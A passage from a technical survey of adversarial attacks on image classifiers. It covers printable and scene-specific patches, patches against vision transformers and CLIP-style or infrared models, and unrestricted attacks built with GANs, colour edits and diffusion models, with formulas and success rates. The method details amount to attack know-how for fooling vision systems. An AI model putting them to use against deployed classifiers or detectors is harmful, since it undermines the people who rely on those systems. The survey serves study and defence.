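The operator $A$ rotates and rescales the patch $p$ according to $\tau$, then pastes it into photograph $x$ at position $l$. This is the masking equation with a mask that moves and changes size. $X$ is a set of training photographs and $L$ is the range of positions. At each step the attacker draws a new photograph, position, size and rotation, and adjusts the patch's colours to raise the target probability. The attack drops the distance limit used in EOT. Because the background keeps changing, the patch has to work without relying on any particular scene.

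Brown and colleagues trained patches on one classifier at a time and also on five together (Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG-16 and VGG-19). As a control, they pasted an ordinary picture of a toaster into the same kinds of photographs. The picture was far less effective than the patch trained to produce the label "toaster", so the patch doesn't work simply by showing the target object. When they laid a printed patch beside a banana, VGG-16's top prediction changed from "banana", with 97% confidence, to "toaster", with 99%.

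A patch this adaptable has to be fairly large. Karmon and colleagues report that it needs to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in roughly 90% of cases, even when the attacker knows the classifier. That is about 95 × 95 pixels on a 299 × 299 photograph.

They also trained reusable 42 × 42 pixel patches, placing them at a random position on a random photograph at each step without rotating or rescaling them. With valid pixel values, these patches made Inception v3 predict the target class on 74.1% of attempts on new photographs and any wrong class on 78.9%. The network's confidence in the target class was at least 90% on only 28.3% of attempts.

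Karmon and colleagues did not try to print their patches, so LaVAN remains an attack on image files. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) describes it as weak under rotation, changes in position and other transformations, but the claim about position is true only of the patches made for one photograph. The gap between 2% and 10% of the image gives a rough idea of how much larger a patch must be to withstand rotation and rescaling, though the experiments also differed in their losses and measures of success.

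### How a small region can outweigh the rest of the picture

Brown and colleagues attribute the effect to how image classifiers are trained. A photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so the network has to learn which object is most prominent. In their account, a patch produces a stronger response than any real object in the scene.

Karmon and colleagues dispute this. They took patched images and computed which pixels would have to change most to restore the right label or remove the wrong one. The 42 × 42 window with the largest single change overlapped the patch in fewer than 1% of cases, and the window with the largest total change overlapped it in at most 5.4%. They conclude that the network does not identify the patch as the source of its mistake.

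Sharma and colleagues go too far in saying that this invalidated Brown's explanation. The test finds the pixels that would most easily undo the mistake, which need not be the pixels that caused it. If a patch has already pushed the target class's score very high, small changes inside the patch may have little effect, and strengthening the original object may correct the mistake more easily.

*STRAP-ViT* (2026) gives a more specific account for vision transformers, similar to Brown's. These networks turn each tile of the image into a list of numbers called a token, and each token gathers information from the others according to attention weights. In this account, an adversarial patch raises the weight on its own token, so the token that the network uses to choose a class takes much of its information from the patch.

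The patch's fine texture seems to matter more than its exact colours. Shao (2023), in *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch*, trained a 70 × 70 pixel patch on one ResNet-50 and tested it on another, separately trained ResNet-50. The patch covered about 10% of each photograph and succeeded on 89.4% of them. Adding the same amount to every colour value left the success rate almost unchanged, at 90.8%. A slight blur, which mixed each pixel with its immediate neighbours, cut the rate to 47.8%.

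Karmon and colleagues' results for different target classes fit this finding. Their patches often contained recognisable fur, eyes or beaks. "Baseball" was a much easier target than "volcano", with average target scores of 0.98 and 0.06 respectively on pictures of bananas. The researchers cautiously suggest that a class with a distinctive local texture is easier to imitate in a small square than one that depends on the layout of the whole scene.

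Position can matter just as much. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) compared placements of 32 × 32 patches on 224 × 224 photographs. They chose some positions with Grad-CAM, a method for finding the parts of an image that most affect a class's score. Against ResNet-50, the success rate was 97.75% at the Grad-CAM position, 4.75% in the centre and 4.98% at random positions. Against the transformer ViT-B/32, however, it was 98.01% in the centre and only 33.39% at the Grad-CAM position. The Grad-CAM heatmap came from a ResNet-50, which may be why it worked so much better against ResNet-50 than against ViT-B/32.

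### Patches that resemble their surroundings

Brown's patches are garish, and LaVAN's look like squares of coloured noise. PS-GAN, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2019, was an early attempt at more natural-looking patches. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks are trained against each other: a generator produces images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones.

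In PS-GAN, the generator starts from an ordinary seed patch, and the discriminator keeps the patched picture close to the clean one, as *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2023) explains. An attention map guides where the patch goes. After training, the generator can make new patches without access to the model under attack, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (2023). *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) rates the patches as less realistic than real scrawls on traffic signs.

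Bai and colleagues took the idea further by fitting each patch to one photograph. They first use Grad-CAM to choose a position. A convolutional network, which slides small learned filters over the image, produces a set of feature maps $F^k$, and each map records where one learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM measures how much each pattern matters to class $c$ and adds up the maps accordingly:

$$a_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial Z_c}{\partial F^k_{ij}}, \qquad h^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k a_k F^k\Big).$$

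$Z_c$ is the raw score for the class and $N$ is the number of positions in a map. The weight $a_k$ is the average rate at which the score rises as the pattern gets stronger. The attacker places the patch where the heatmap $h^c$ is highest, which is where patterns that support the class appear. An attacker with no access to the victim computes the heatmap on another trained network.

A chain of generators makes the patch, working from coarse to fine. Bai and colleagues shrink the photograph to several sizes. At the smallest size, the first generator turns random noise into a rough patch. The next generator enlarges that patch, adds fresh noise and fills in more detail, and so on up to full size. Each generator has its own discriminator, which compares the patched photograph with the original at the same scale. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*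 (2022) describes this as repeating PS-GAN's process along a chain. Training finishes at one scale before it starts at the next.

The loss at each scale has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{tv}}.$$

The attack term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ pushes the classifier towards a wrong label, using the function that Carlini and Wagner developed for perturbations. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}$ trains the generator against the discriminator so that the patched photograph passes for the original. The reconstruction term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the squared difference between the patch and the part of the photograph it replaces. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{tv}}$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle. The constants $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_3$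 set how much weight the disguise gets relative to the attack.

Bai and colleagues tested 40 × 40 patches made for Inception v3, first on that network and then on others. The table shows the share of patched images each network mislabelled.

| Patch | Inception v3 (white-box) | MNASNet (black-box) | GoogLeNet (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 99.58% | 83.68% | 99.25% |
| PS-GAN | 88.01% | 83.54% | 99.50% |
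| Brown and colleagues | 56.94% | 72.59% | 97.20% |
| LaVAN | 48.33% | 83.30% | 99.00% |

The white-box lead is large, but the comparison is uneven. Bai and colleagues trained a new set of generators for each photograph, while Brown's patch was meant to work in any scene, and at a much larger size than 40 × 40. It isn't surprising that patches tailored to each photograph did better. The test was also small, with only 100 photographs, ten from each of ten classes. Bai and colleagues produced 1,000 patches for each photograph, so the 100,000 patched images show only 100 scenes.

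The black-box figures are harder to trust. Brown's patch and LaVAN did far better on GoogLeNet than on the network under direct attack, the opposite of what normally happens when attacks transfer. For Bai and colleagues' own patches, GoogLeNet's error rate stayed between 99.19% and 99.36% in all ten classes. Such uniform results suggest a cause other than the patches. The test counts every mislabelled image as a success, including any that the network got wrong without a patch, and the paper doesn't report accuracy on the clean photographs in this test.

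The attack succeeded less often against classifiers trained to resist perturbations and when the patches were printed and photographed in the street. In a user study, people noticed these patches much less often than earlier ones.

### What it costs to hide a patch

Contrast and reuse make a patch powerful, but they also make it easy to see. Bai and colleagues' patches change some pixel values by as much as 200 on the 0-to-255 scale, whereas a typical perturbation attack allows a change of at most 8. These patches avoid attention only because each one matches the photograph around it, so the attacker has to make a new patch for every scene. Shao objects to scene-specific patches because attackers use patches mainly to train one once and put it anywhere.

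An attacker can also disguise a patch and keep it reusable, but this weakens the attack. Brown and colleagues forced some patches to stay close to a chosen picture, such as a tie-dye pattern. Karmon and colleagues estimate that a disguised patch has to cover about 35% of the image to do what an undisguised one does with 10%. Sharma and colleagues see a general trade-off, because strong attacks need large changes with few rules about structure, and the results look irregular and out of place.

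Shao tried to make a reusable patch less visible by narrowing its range of brightness, with a penalty that pulled the colours towards white. With about a third of the full range, the patch still worked on 89.5% of photographs, but the narrower range made it less effective when something disturbed it. Shao's results for the 70 × 70 patch, with blur and with random colour errors like those of a printer, were as follows.

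| Brightness range | Undisturbed | Slight blur | Colour errors up to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full) | 89.4% | 47.8% | 83.3% |
| 0.35 | 89.5% | 22.7% | 67.2% |
| 0.24 | 74.2% | 10.1% | 27.3% |

A bright patch has enough contrast to tolerate the errors that printing and photography introduce. A patch muted to hide it has less contrast to lose, so success rates on clean image files overstate how well it works when printed and photographed more than they do for a bright patch. Enlarging a muted patch recovers some of the lost success. When Shao enlarged the weakest one from 70 × 70 to 112 × 112 pixels, its success rate without disturbances rose from 74.2% to 88.4%.

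### Newer classifiers

Old patches transfer badly to newer networks. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested ten published patches on ten ImageNet classifiers. The patches had been optimised on the older networks AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet. They produced their target label on 46.11% of images for ResNet-18, 7.04% for the larger ResNet-50 and 0.71% for the transformer ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16's accuracy fell only from 85.10% to 82.68%.

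Two of their other results make the patches look more harmful. The patches cut VGG-16's accuracy from 78.30% to 46.45%, although the model predicted the target label only 11.74% of the time, so a patch can cause many errors without producing the label its maker wanted. Adding Gaussian noise to the whole image raised targeted success to 27.72% on ResNet-50 and 4.14% on ViT-B/16.

Transformers are much more vulnerable to patches made for them. Kazoom and colleagues trained a generator to turn a seed patch into one that produces a chosen label. With 32 × 32 patches, about 2% of the image, the attack succeeded on 98.38% of images against ViT-B/16 and 99.30% against Swin-B/16, another transformer. A separate classifier also assigned the target label to most of the patches on their own, so they seem to work partly as miniature pictures of the target class. The paper calls the attack black-box because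 it uses a substitute model to choose the patch's position. However, the generator is trained by following the gradient of a loss that includes the victim model's probability for the target label, so the attacker needs more access than "black-box" suggests.

In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) also made a separate patch for each model they attacked. They adapted a method designed for convolutional networks, with simulated creases in cloth added to EOT, and tested it on four transformers that decide whether a picture shows a person. Success rates ranged from 40.04% to 99.97%, with 65.17% on the most recent model, a version of DINOv3. The patches covered 30 to 60% of the image at random positions, so they must often have hidden much of the person, and simple obstruction could explain some of the errors. The experiment shows that the method carries over to transformers,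 but it gives little evidence about whether a single patch does.

Vision-language models such as CLIP can classify images without a fixed output for each class, which gives patch attackers a different target. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) explains that CLIP converts the image into a list of numbers, does the same for phrases such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose phrase is the closest match. A patch that changes the image's numbers enough can therefore change the label, even if it was trained without labels.

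In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used this approach on models that process infrared images. Fine texture tends to vanish in infrared, so they built the patch from a grid of curved lines. They searched for line shapes that pushed the model's internal representations of pictures of people away from the ways they normally vary. Their version of EOT averages over photographs, camera conditions and the bending of cloth. One shared patch made several models worse at classification, captioning and answering questions about the image, with some transfer between models. The search needs no gradients, but the attacker must read the model's internal representation of each image, which a service that returns only labels or text does not provide.

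## Unrestricted attacks: any change that leaves the image believable

An unrestricted attack is not limited by a norm budget or confined to a small region, but people must still find the image believable and see the right class in it. In 2018 Song and colleagues made this requirement into a definition and built a method for finding images that meet it.

### Two definitions, one inside the other

Song and colleagues define both kinds of adversarial image with the same ingredients: the classifier $f$, the set $\mathcal{O}$ of believable images and the human oracle $o$. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a set of test images. If $x$ is an original and $x'$ is the attacker's image, the perturbation-based adversarial images are

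$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{\, x' \in \mathcal{O} : \exists\, x \in \mathcal{T},\ \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon,\ f(x) = o(x) = o(x') \ne f(x') \,\}.$$

In words, some test image lies within $\varepsilon$ of $x'$, the classifier labels that test image correctly, people give both images the same label, and the classifier gets $x'$ wrong. The unrestricted adversarial images are

$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{\, x' \in \mathcal{O} : o(x') \ne f(x') \,\}.$$

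Every image in $\mathcal{A}_p$ is believable and mislabelled. The second definition asks for nothing more, so $\mathcal{A}_p$ is a subset of $\mathcal{A}_u$.

The second definition doesn't mention an attacker at all. If people label an untouched photograph "bicycle" and the classifier labels it "bird", the photograph belongs to $\mathcal{A}_u$, and an attacker can simply go looking for such pictures. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, call this guess-and-check and list it as an attack beside pixel changes and rotations. (Their lead author, Tom Brown, also led the work on the first adversarial patch.)

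They also estimate what share of all possible images a perturbation attacker can reach. A budget of 16 levels in either direction leaves about 32 of a pixel's 256 possible values, so each pixel cuts the reachable share by a factor of 8. A 229×229 image has 52,441 pixels. Together, the norm balls around 40,152 ImageNet test images hold only about one possible image in $10^{47{,}354}$. (The paper prints $10^{4494}$, apparently an arithmetic slip.) But nearly all the images outside the balls look like static, so this figure greatly exaggerates how many believable pictures the second definition adds.

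*SCOOTER* defines unrestricted attacks differently, including only changes that no pixel norm characterises. Under this definition, perturbation attacks are a separate kind instead of a subset of unrestricted attacks.

### Searching a generator for mistakes

Song and colleagues trained an AC-GAN as a stand-in for $\mathcal{O}$ so they could produce unrestricted images. An AC-GAN is a generative adversarial network whose generator $g$ takes a label $y$ and a latent code $z$. The code is a list of $m$ random numbers that determines features the label doesn't specify, such as the slant of a digit. An auxiliary classifier $c$ learns to classify real and generated images, which pushes the generator to produce images that match their labels. The researchers used every image in each dataset, including test images, because they assumed attackers can collect many images.

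The attacker fixes the label at the class people should see, $y_s$, and searches for a code whose picture the victim model assigns to a wrong class, $y_t$. The search minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\log f(y_t \mid g(z, y_s)),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big( |z_i - z_i^0| - \varepsilon,\ 0 \big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\log c(y_s \mid g(z, y_s)).$$

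$\mathcal{L}_0$ falls as the victim $f$ becomes more confident in the wrong label. $\mathcal{L}_1$ keeps the code near its random starting point $z^0$. Each number in the code can move by up to $\varepsilon$ without adding to the loss, but any further movement increases it. Without this term, the search might arrive at the same picture every time. $\mathcal{L}_2$ falls as the auxiliary classifier $c$ becomes more confident in the intended class. Song and colleagues guessed that $c$ and $f$ make largely unrelated mistakes, so $c$ could help keep the picture in its intended class while $f$ misclassifies it.

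In each attempt, the attacker draws a starting code, takes between 100 and 500 gradient steps, and checks the victim classifier's prediction. If the attempt fails, the attacker draws a new code and tries again. The attack is white-box because the gradient is computed from the victim back through the generator to $z$.

The published settings give $\mathcal{L}_2$ a weight of zero in every run on MNIST's handwritten digits, so the researchers relied on the generator alone to draw the right digit and on people to catch its failures.

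A second version of the attack adds a small trainable pattern to the generated picture:

$$x' = g(z, y_s) + \varepsilon_{\text{attack}} \tanh(\tau).$$

The attacker optimises $\tau$ along with $z$, and $\tanh$ keeps every value of the pattern within $\varepsilon_{\text{attack}}$. If the attacker replaces the generator with a catalogue of test images and keeps $z$ fixed, the attack only optimises a bounded pattern on an existing image, which is close to FGSM or PGD.

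### The test against certified classifiers

Song and colleagues tried the basic version on two certified classifiers for MNIST, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and the other by Kolter and Wong. Each came with a proven upper limit on how often perturbations within an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1 could succeed. The table compares those limits with the share of generated digits, all mislabelled by the classifiers, that people recognised as the intended digit.

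| Certified classifier | Limit on success of perturbations | Success of generated digits | Success for the digit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 35.0% | 86.6% | 48.3% |
| Kolter and Wong | 5.8% | 88.8% | 57.3% |

These results do not contradict the proofs, as Song and colleagues point out. Each proof covers only the pictures within 0.1 of a particular digit in the dataset. A generated 7 with a slightly different slant falls outside that range, because it has white pixels where the nearest 7 in the dataset has black ones. The distance between them is therefore close to 1, about ten times the budget.

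The percentages also measure different things. The 5.8% is an upper bound on the share of dataset digits that a perturbation could make the classifier get wrong, while the 88.8% comes from people's answers about digits the classifier had already misclassified.

A perturbation attacker can reach similar success rates with a larger budget, but the changes are easier to see. With budgets of 0.31 and 0.2, PGD succeeded against the two classifiers on 86.0% and 83.5% of digits, respectively. When Song and colleagues paired each adversarial digit with a real one, people picked out PGD's digit 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, and the generated digit 76.8% and 78.2% of the time. The generated digits were harder to spot, but people still did much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

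The attack also worked on networks trained to resist perturbations. The best published perturbation attack on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had succeeded on 10.4% of images, while 85.2% of the digits generated to fool that network passed the human check. The pass rate was 84.2% for images generated to fool a network that reads photographed house numbers, and 91.1% for a network that sorts celebrity portraits by gender. Perturbations had succeeded more often against the house-number network, at 59.9%, than against the other two.

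The digits that had fooled Mądry's network and passed the human check transferred less well to five other classifiers, which mislabelled between 4.9% and 22.9% of them. Adding a trainable pattern of up to 0.3 raised the range to between 15.1% and 37.0%. Much of the stronger transfer therefore came from an ordinary perturbation on top of the generated digit.

### Editing colour, shape and attributes

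Most later attacks start from an existing photograph and change something that people overlook or accept. The simplest edits need no generative model.

SemanticAdv, which Hosseini and Poovendran introduced in 2018, describes each pixel by its hue (its place on the colour wheel), its saturation (how far it is from grey) and its value (how bright it is). As *SCOOTER* explains, the attack shifts hue and saturation but leaves value unchanged. This preserves outlines and shading, so objects keep their shapes, but a pixel's red, green and blue numbers can change greatly. Turning a pure red pixel, (1, 0, 0), into a pure green one, (0, 1, 0), leaves its value at 1 but changes two of its three numbers by the maximum amount. The method fails where colour carries meaning. A green face looks wrong, and an orange shifted toward yellow may look like a lemon, which changes the label a human would give it.

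Other attacks recolour regions separately, because a wall looks natural in many colours but a sky or a person does not. Natural Color Fool (NCF) divides the picture into segments and recolours each one with colours that the same kind of thing has in a large collection of photographs. Another attack, cAdv, takes colour hints from the picture, alters them and feeds them to a network that colourises images. In *SCOOTER*'s tests, both left obvious traces, with NCF often spreading strong colour over the entire picture and cAdv adding conspicuous patches. The original papers showed milder examples. *SCOOTER* suggests that those examples may have been chosen because they were flattering, or that its own victim model, which was harder to fool, required cruder changes.

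Geometric attacks move the colours in an image without changing them, by rotating the picture, shifting it or warping it smoothly. Rotation and shifting involve only a few numbers, so the attacker can try a grid of combinations without computing a gradient. People easily recognise a tilted bicycle, but rotation can also change what an image shows, as when a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9.

How much accuracy a classifier loses depends heavily on its training. The code page for *unrestricted adversarial examples*, the contest that Brown and colleagues proposed, lists results for two undefended networks that separate birds from bicycles. The scores cover only the 80% of pictures on which each network was most confident. The network trained on pictures of the two classes fell from 98.8% accuracy on clean pictures to 49.5% under rotations and shifts. The one trained on ImageNet fell only from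 100% to 92.2%, although an $L_\infty$ attack cut its accuracy to 1.6%.

An attacker can also edit a named attribute, such as the hair colour in a portrait, using a generative model that has learned how faces vary to keep the result looking like a face. This works best for subjects with well-understood attributes. Researchers have applied it especially to faces (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*). The attack can fail when the attribute bears on the label. Adding a beard may fool a gender classifier, but it may also change people's answers.

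Chen and colleagues add that colour and attribute attacks generally transfer less well than the best pixel-based attacks, even though they make larger and more meaningful changes.

### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to make pictures by removing noise. In training, it sees images mixed with random noise,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon,$$

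where $x_0$ is a clean image, $\epsilon$ is noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks towards zero as the step number $t$ rises. A network learns to predict $\epsilon$. To create a picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little of what it predicts at each step. The early steps tend to settle the layout, and the later ones fill in detail.

DiffAttack, the method of Chen and colleagues, edits a photograph partway through this process. It uses Stable Diffusion, an openly available model that works on a compressed version of the image. The attacker first runs the model's steps backwards from the photograph to a partly noisy code $x_t$. Removing the noise again would reproduce the photograph almost exactly. The attacker instead adjusts $x_t$ so that the restored picture fools a substitute classifier:

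$$\min_{x_t}\ \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{transfer}} + \gamma \mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$ is the negative of the substitute's cross-entropy loss, so lowering it pushes the classifier away from the correct label.

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{transfer}}$ uses the diffusion model as a second, indirect classifier. Stable Diffusion links words to parts of a picture through attention maps, and the map for "lizard" is normally strongest over the lizard. The attack lowers the map's variance, which spreads the attention evenly over the picture. Chen and colleagues reason that if the diffusion model can no longer locate the lizard, other classifiers may also fail to recognize it.

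$\mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}}$ keeps a different set of attention maps, which record how parts of the picture relate to one another, close to those of an unaltered copy.

The attacker must also choose how far back to run the model. Too little noise leaves hardly any room to attack, but with more noise, each change passes through more steps and can distort the whole picture. Chen and colleagues work only in the late steps, where the layout is already fixed. They also tried changing the text that guides the model instead of the image code, but those attacks transferred poorly.

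AdvPP, which Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, introduced, treats the attack as drawing samples from a product of two distributions:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x') \propto p_{\text{vic}}(x' \mid \hat{y})\; p_{\text{dis}}(x' \mid x).$$

The first factor is large when the victim model gives the target label $\hat{y}$ a high score, and the second is large when $x'$ resembles the original $x$. Penalising squared $L_2$ distance amounts to using a bell-shaped distribution centred on $x$ for the second factor. Zhang and colleagues replace that distribution with a generative model. In one version, the attacker decides which changes keep the meaning, such as scaling, rotating or bending a digit, and trains the model on copies of $x$ altered in those ways. In the other, the attacker fine-tunes a pretrained diffusion model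 on the single photograph so that it produces variations of it. At each generation step, the attacker then adjusts the model's prediction to make the finished picture more likely to get the target label.

A third method, ACA, maps the photograph to a point on a surface of plausible images inside a diffusion model and moves along that surface. Computing the exact gradient through every denoising step takes a lot of computing resources, so ACA approximates it.

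All three depend on the diffusion model to keep the image believable, but in *SCOOTER*'s tests each failed differently. DiffAttack smoothed textures unnaturally and garbled text. AdvPP deformed the background. ACA often produced what amounted to a new picture, with the main object drawn in an abstract style.

Diffusion models can also create adversarial images from scratch, as Song's generator did. *AdvDiff* (2023) raises the likelihood of the attacker's target label during generation instead of searching for a suitable code beforehand. The paper argues that this produces better images than running PGD on finished ones, since PGD adds noisy patterns.

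Other methods combine diffusion with familiar techniques. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) describes Diff-PGD, which takes PGD's gradient steps but adds and removes noise along the way so that the result stays close to natural images. StealthDiffusion optimises the latent code and adds a module to keep the image consistent with the original. *AdvAD* (2025) criticises unrestricted attacks for sometimes producing unnatural textures or changing the meaning, especially in complicated scenes. Its method models the attack as a path from noise to an adversarial image and aims for the weakest change that still fools the classifier, which brings it closer to perturbation attacks.

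Developers of these attacks usually report high success, but they choose which models to attack and which settings to use. *SCOOTER* compares six attacks more fairly by running them on the same model and the same 2,966 ImageNet photographs, all of which the model had labelled correctly. The model was a ResNet-50 trained to resist $L_\infty$ perturbations of 4/255.

| Attack | What it edits | Photographs that fooled the network |
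|---|---|---|
| NCF | Colours of regions | 92.2% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion code | 45.2% |
| ACA | Diffusion code | 42.8% |
| cAdv | Colours of regions | 30.8% |
| SemanticAdv | Hue and saturation | 14.2% |
| AdvPP | Diffusion sampling | 8.1% |

An older attack, from 2022, that paints regions in strong colours had a much higher success rate than all three diffusion attacks. AdvPP had the lowest rate, although its paper reports higher success against defences than earlier methods. These rates are based only on the network's answers, and people did not take images from any of the six attacks for unaltered photographs. How well the images fooled four other networks was almost unrelated to how real they looked.

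### Why people have to check the label

A researcher who changes each pixel by at most 8/255 can safely reuse the original image's label. An unrestricted attack may change what the image shows, so the original label may no longer be correct. The search for an adversarial image can make this more likely, because the most direct way to get a good classifier to label an image "7" is to draw a 7.

Zhang and colleagues saw this when they generated digits using only the victim classifier's score for a target label. An ordinary classifier produced vague shapes, but one trained to resist perturbations produced legible digits of the target class. When they added a penalty on $L_2$ distance, the results showed traces of both the original digit and the target. A more robust classifier therefore makes it more likely that an attack counted as successful has changed the picture's true class.

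Song and colleagues argue that when the generator and the classifier disagree about a picture, the classifier is more likely to be wrong. A generator turns a short code into a large image, while a classifier reduces a large image to a few scores. For random linear functions, they prove a bound suggesting that the generator's output is less sensitive to small changes in its input than the classifier's. The proof assumes independent, bounded weights, which trained networks don't have, and the researchers say they have not rigorously extended it to non-linear functions. Even if the argument holds on average, it doesn't guarantee that a particular image shows what the generator intended. In the test against Raghunathan's classifier, more than half of the images meant to be 1s failed the human check.

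Another classifier can't settle the question either, because it may share the attacked classifier's mistakes. People therefore have to judge the images, and the result depends on how many of them must agree. Song and colleagues took the majority vote of five workers. All five agreed on only around half of the images, depending on the dataset, so requiring unanimity would have lowered the reported success rates considerably. Song and colleagues also chose digits and gender because workers find these easier to label than the classes in CIFAR-10. ImageNet has a thousand classes, many of them breeds and species, and an ordinary worker may not know the right one even for the original photograph.

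*SCOOTER* reviewed the field and found that many papers either never evaluate image quality or use automatic scores, which predict human perception poorly. Asking people whether a picture looks altered, as *SCOOTER* did, doesn't establish that it still shows the right thing, because a seamless picture of the wrong animal would also look unaltered.

Labels are less of a problem for attackers than for researchers, who have to pay other people to look at thousands of pictures to get a success rate. An attacker who needs to get one picture past a filter can look at it and judge what it shows.

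### The 2018 contest

Brown and colleagues tried to build human judgement into the rules of a public competition, the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge. Defenders would submit a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would receive its code and parameters and could submit any picture. The defence would fail if the classifier confidently labelled even one clear picture of a bird "bicycle", or the reverse. Abstaining on an attacker's picture never counted as a failure, but to qualify, a classifier had to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures.

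The organisers chose two such different classes so that people could reliably label any picture. At least three judges would examine each submission, and all of them had to be certain. The object had to be real, fully visible and fill at least half the picture. These conditions rule out many changes an "unrestricted" attacker might make, such as hiding part of the bird behind a sticker, but they make the human label hard to dispute. Either side could still appeal. Half the prize money was to go to the first defence to survive for 90 days, and the other half to attackers.

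Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks: one that rotates and shifts the image, and two that change its pixels. They knew that passing the warm-up would prove little about robustness. Their paper includes a few lines of code that stop both pixel attacks by adding random noise to the input and rounding the classifier's output to 0 or 1. This leaves the attacks without useful feedback but doesn't make the classifier any more robust.

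In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a defence that scored 100% on all three attacks. According to an April 2020 status note preserved by Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, the organisers were checking the entry and "preparing to launch" the full contest. The project's code last changed on 17 September 2020, and Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples* listing still showed that date in December 2025. No announcement replaced the note, so the full contest apparently never opened and nobody won the 90-day prize.

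A later competition moved the problem to ImageNet. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) says the attacker makes "large and visible modifications" that don't affect how people normally see the picture. *SCOOTER* describes both contests as also requiring that people not notice the modification. That is a much stricter requirement, and the judges' instructions in 2018 did not include it.

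### What the attacker pays

Colour shifts and rotations take almost no computation. More convincing edits require a generative model that can produce the right kind of picture. Song and colleagues trained one for each dataset, and AdvPP trains or fine-tunes one for each photograph. Stable Diffusion has reduced this work for attackers who can use it without retraining it, as DiffAttack does.

The extra computing time is harder to avoid. Each step of a PGD attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the classifier. DiffAttack also has to run several denoising steps and carry the gradient back through all of them each time it adjusts the code.

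An attacker without the victim's gradient must again use either transfer, as Chen and colleagues do, or queries. Even a modest grid of 31 angles and 25 shifts takes 775 queries per photograph. Searching a diffusion model's code takes more, because Stable Diffusion's code for a picture 512 pixels square has 16,384 numbers, and testing them one at a time would take more than 16,000 queries for a single gradient step. Random search can reduce the number of queries, but the attacker must still run the diffusion model to make the picture for each one.

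## What people notice in each kind of attack

Researchers often call adversarial images "imperceptible" without saying what people are supposed to miss. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, point out that even "similar" is ambiguous, since two pictures may be similar because both contain the colour blue or because nobody can tell them apart. At least four questions are involved:

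- Can people tell the image from the original when they see both side by side?
- Does the image look altered when they see it on its own?
- Do they still give it the same label?
- If the attacker has altered a real object, does it arouse suspicion where it stands?

People can notice a change to an image without finding it suspicious. A photograph tilted by a few degrees is easy to tell from the original, but it looks ordinary on its own and its correct label stays the same. Drivers can see a sticker on a road sign, but few may wonder why it is there.

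In a perturbation attack, people shouldn't be able to tell the altered image from the original when they see the two side by side. If they can't, they have no reason to find the altered image odd or to label it differently. Most patches are obvious in that comparison. They usually leave the main object in view, so people rarely doubt the label, and whether the patch looks out of place matters more. An unrestricted attack depends above all on the label people give the image. When the attacker edits a photograph instead of generating a new picture, many researchers also expect the result to look unaltered to someone who hasn't seen the original.

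### Small distances and similar looks

A norm cannot stand in for human judgement of visual similarity, because an image can look the same as the original yet lie outside the budget, or lie within the budget yet look different.

Small rotations and shifts can change an image's pixel values a lot without changing what people see in it. Sharif and colleagues reproduce two 32 × 32 photographs, of a dog and a horse, that a classifier labelled a cat and a truck after other researchers had moved them slightly. People still see a dog and a horse. But at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each picture changed, the largest change was at least 0.87 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the $L_2$ distance was at least 15.83. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows a change of 0.031 per value and an $L_2$ distance of about 1.7. The changes are so large because moving an edge swaps dark pixels for light ones, as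 with the slanted digits in Song and colleagues' test.

Sharif and colleagues looked for images that are close to an original but that people label differently, to show that a small distance isn't enough. They ran three online studies, one for each norm, with 399 people in the United States. Each person labelled 25 images, choosing from ten classes. Some people saw untouched images, some saw ordinary adversarial images, and some saw images designed to mislead both people and the classifier. The table gives the share of correct labels.

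| Size of the change | Untouched images | Ordinary adversarial images | Images designed to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$: 4 to 5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
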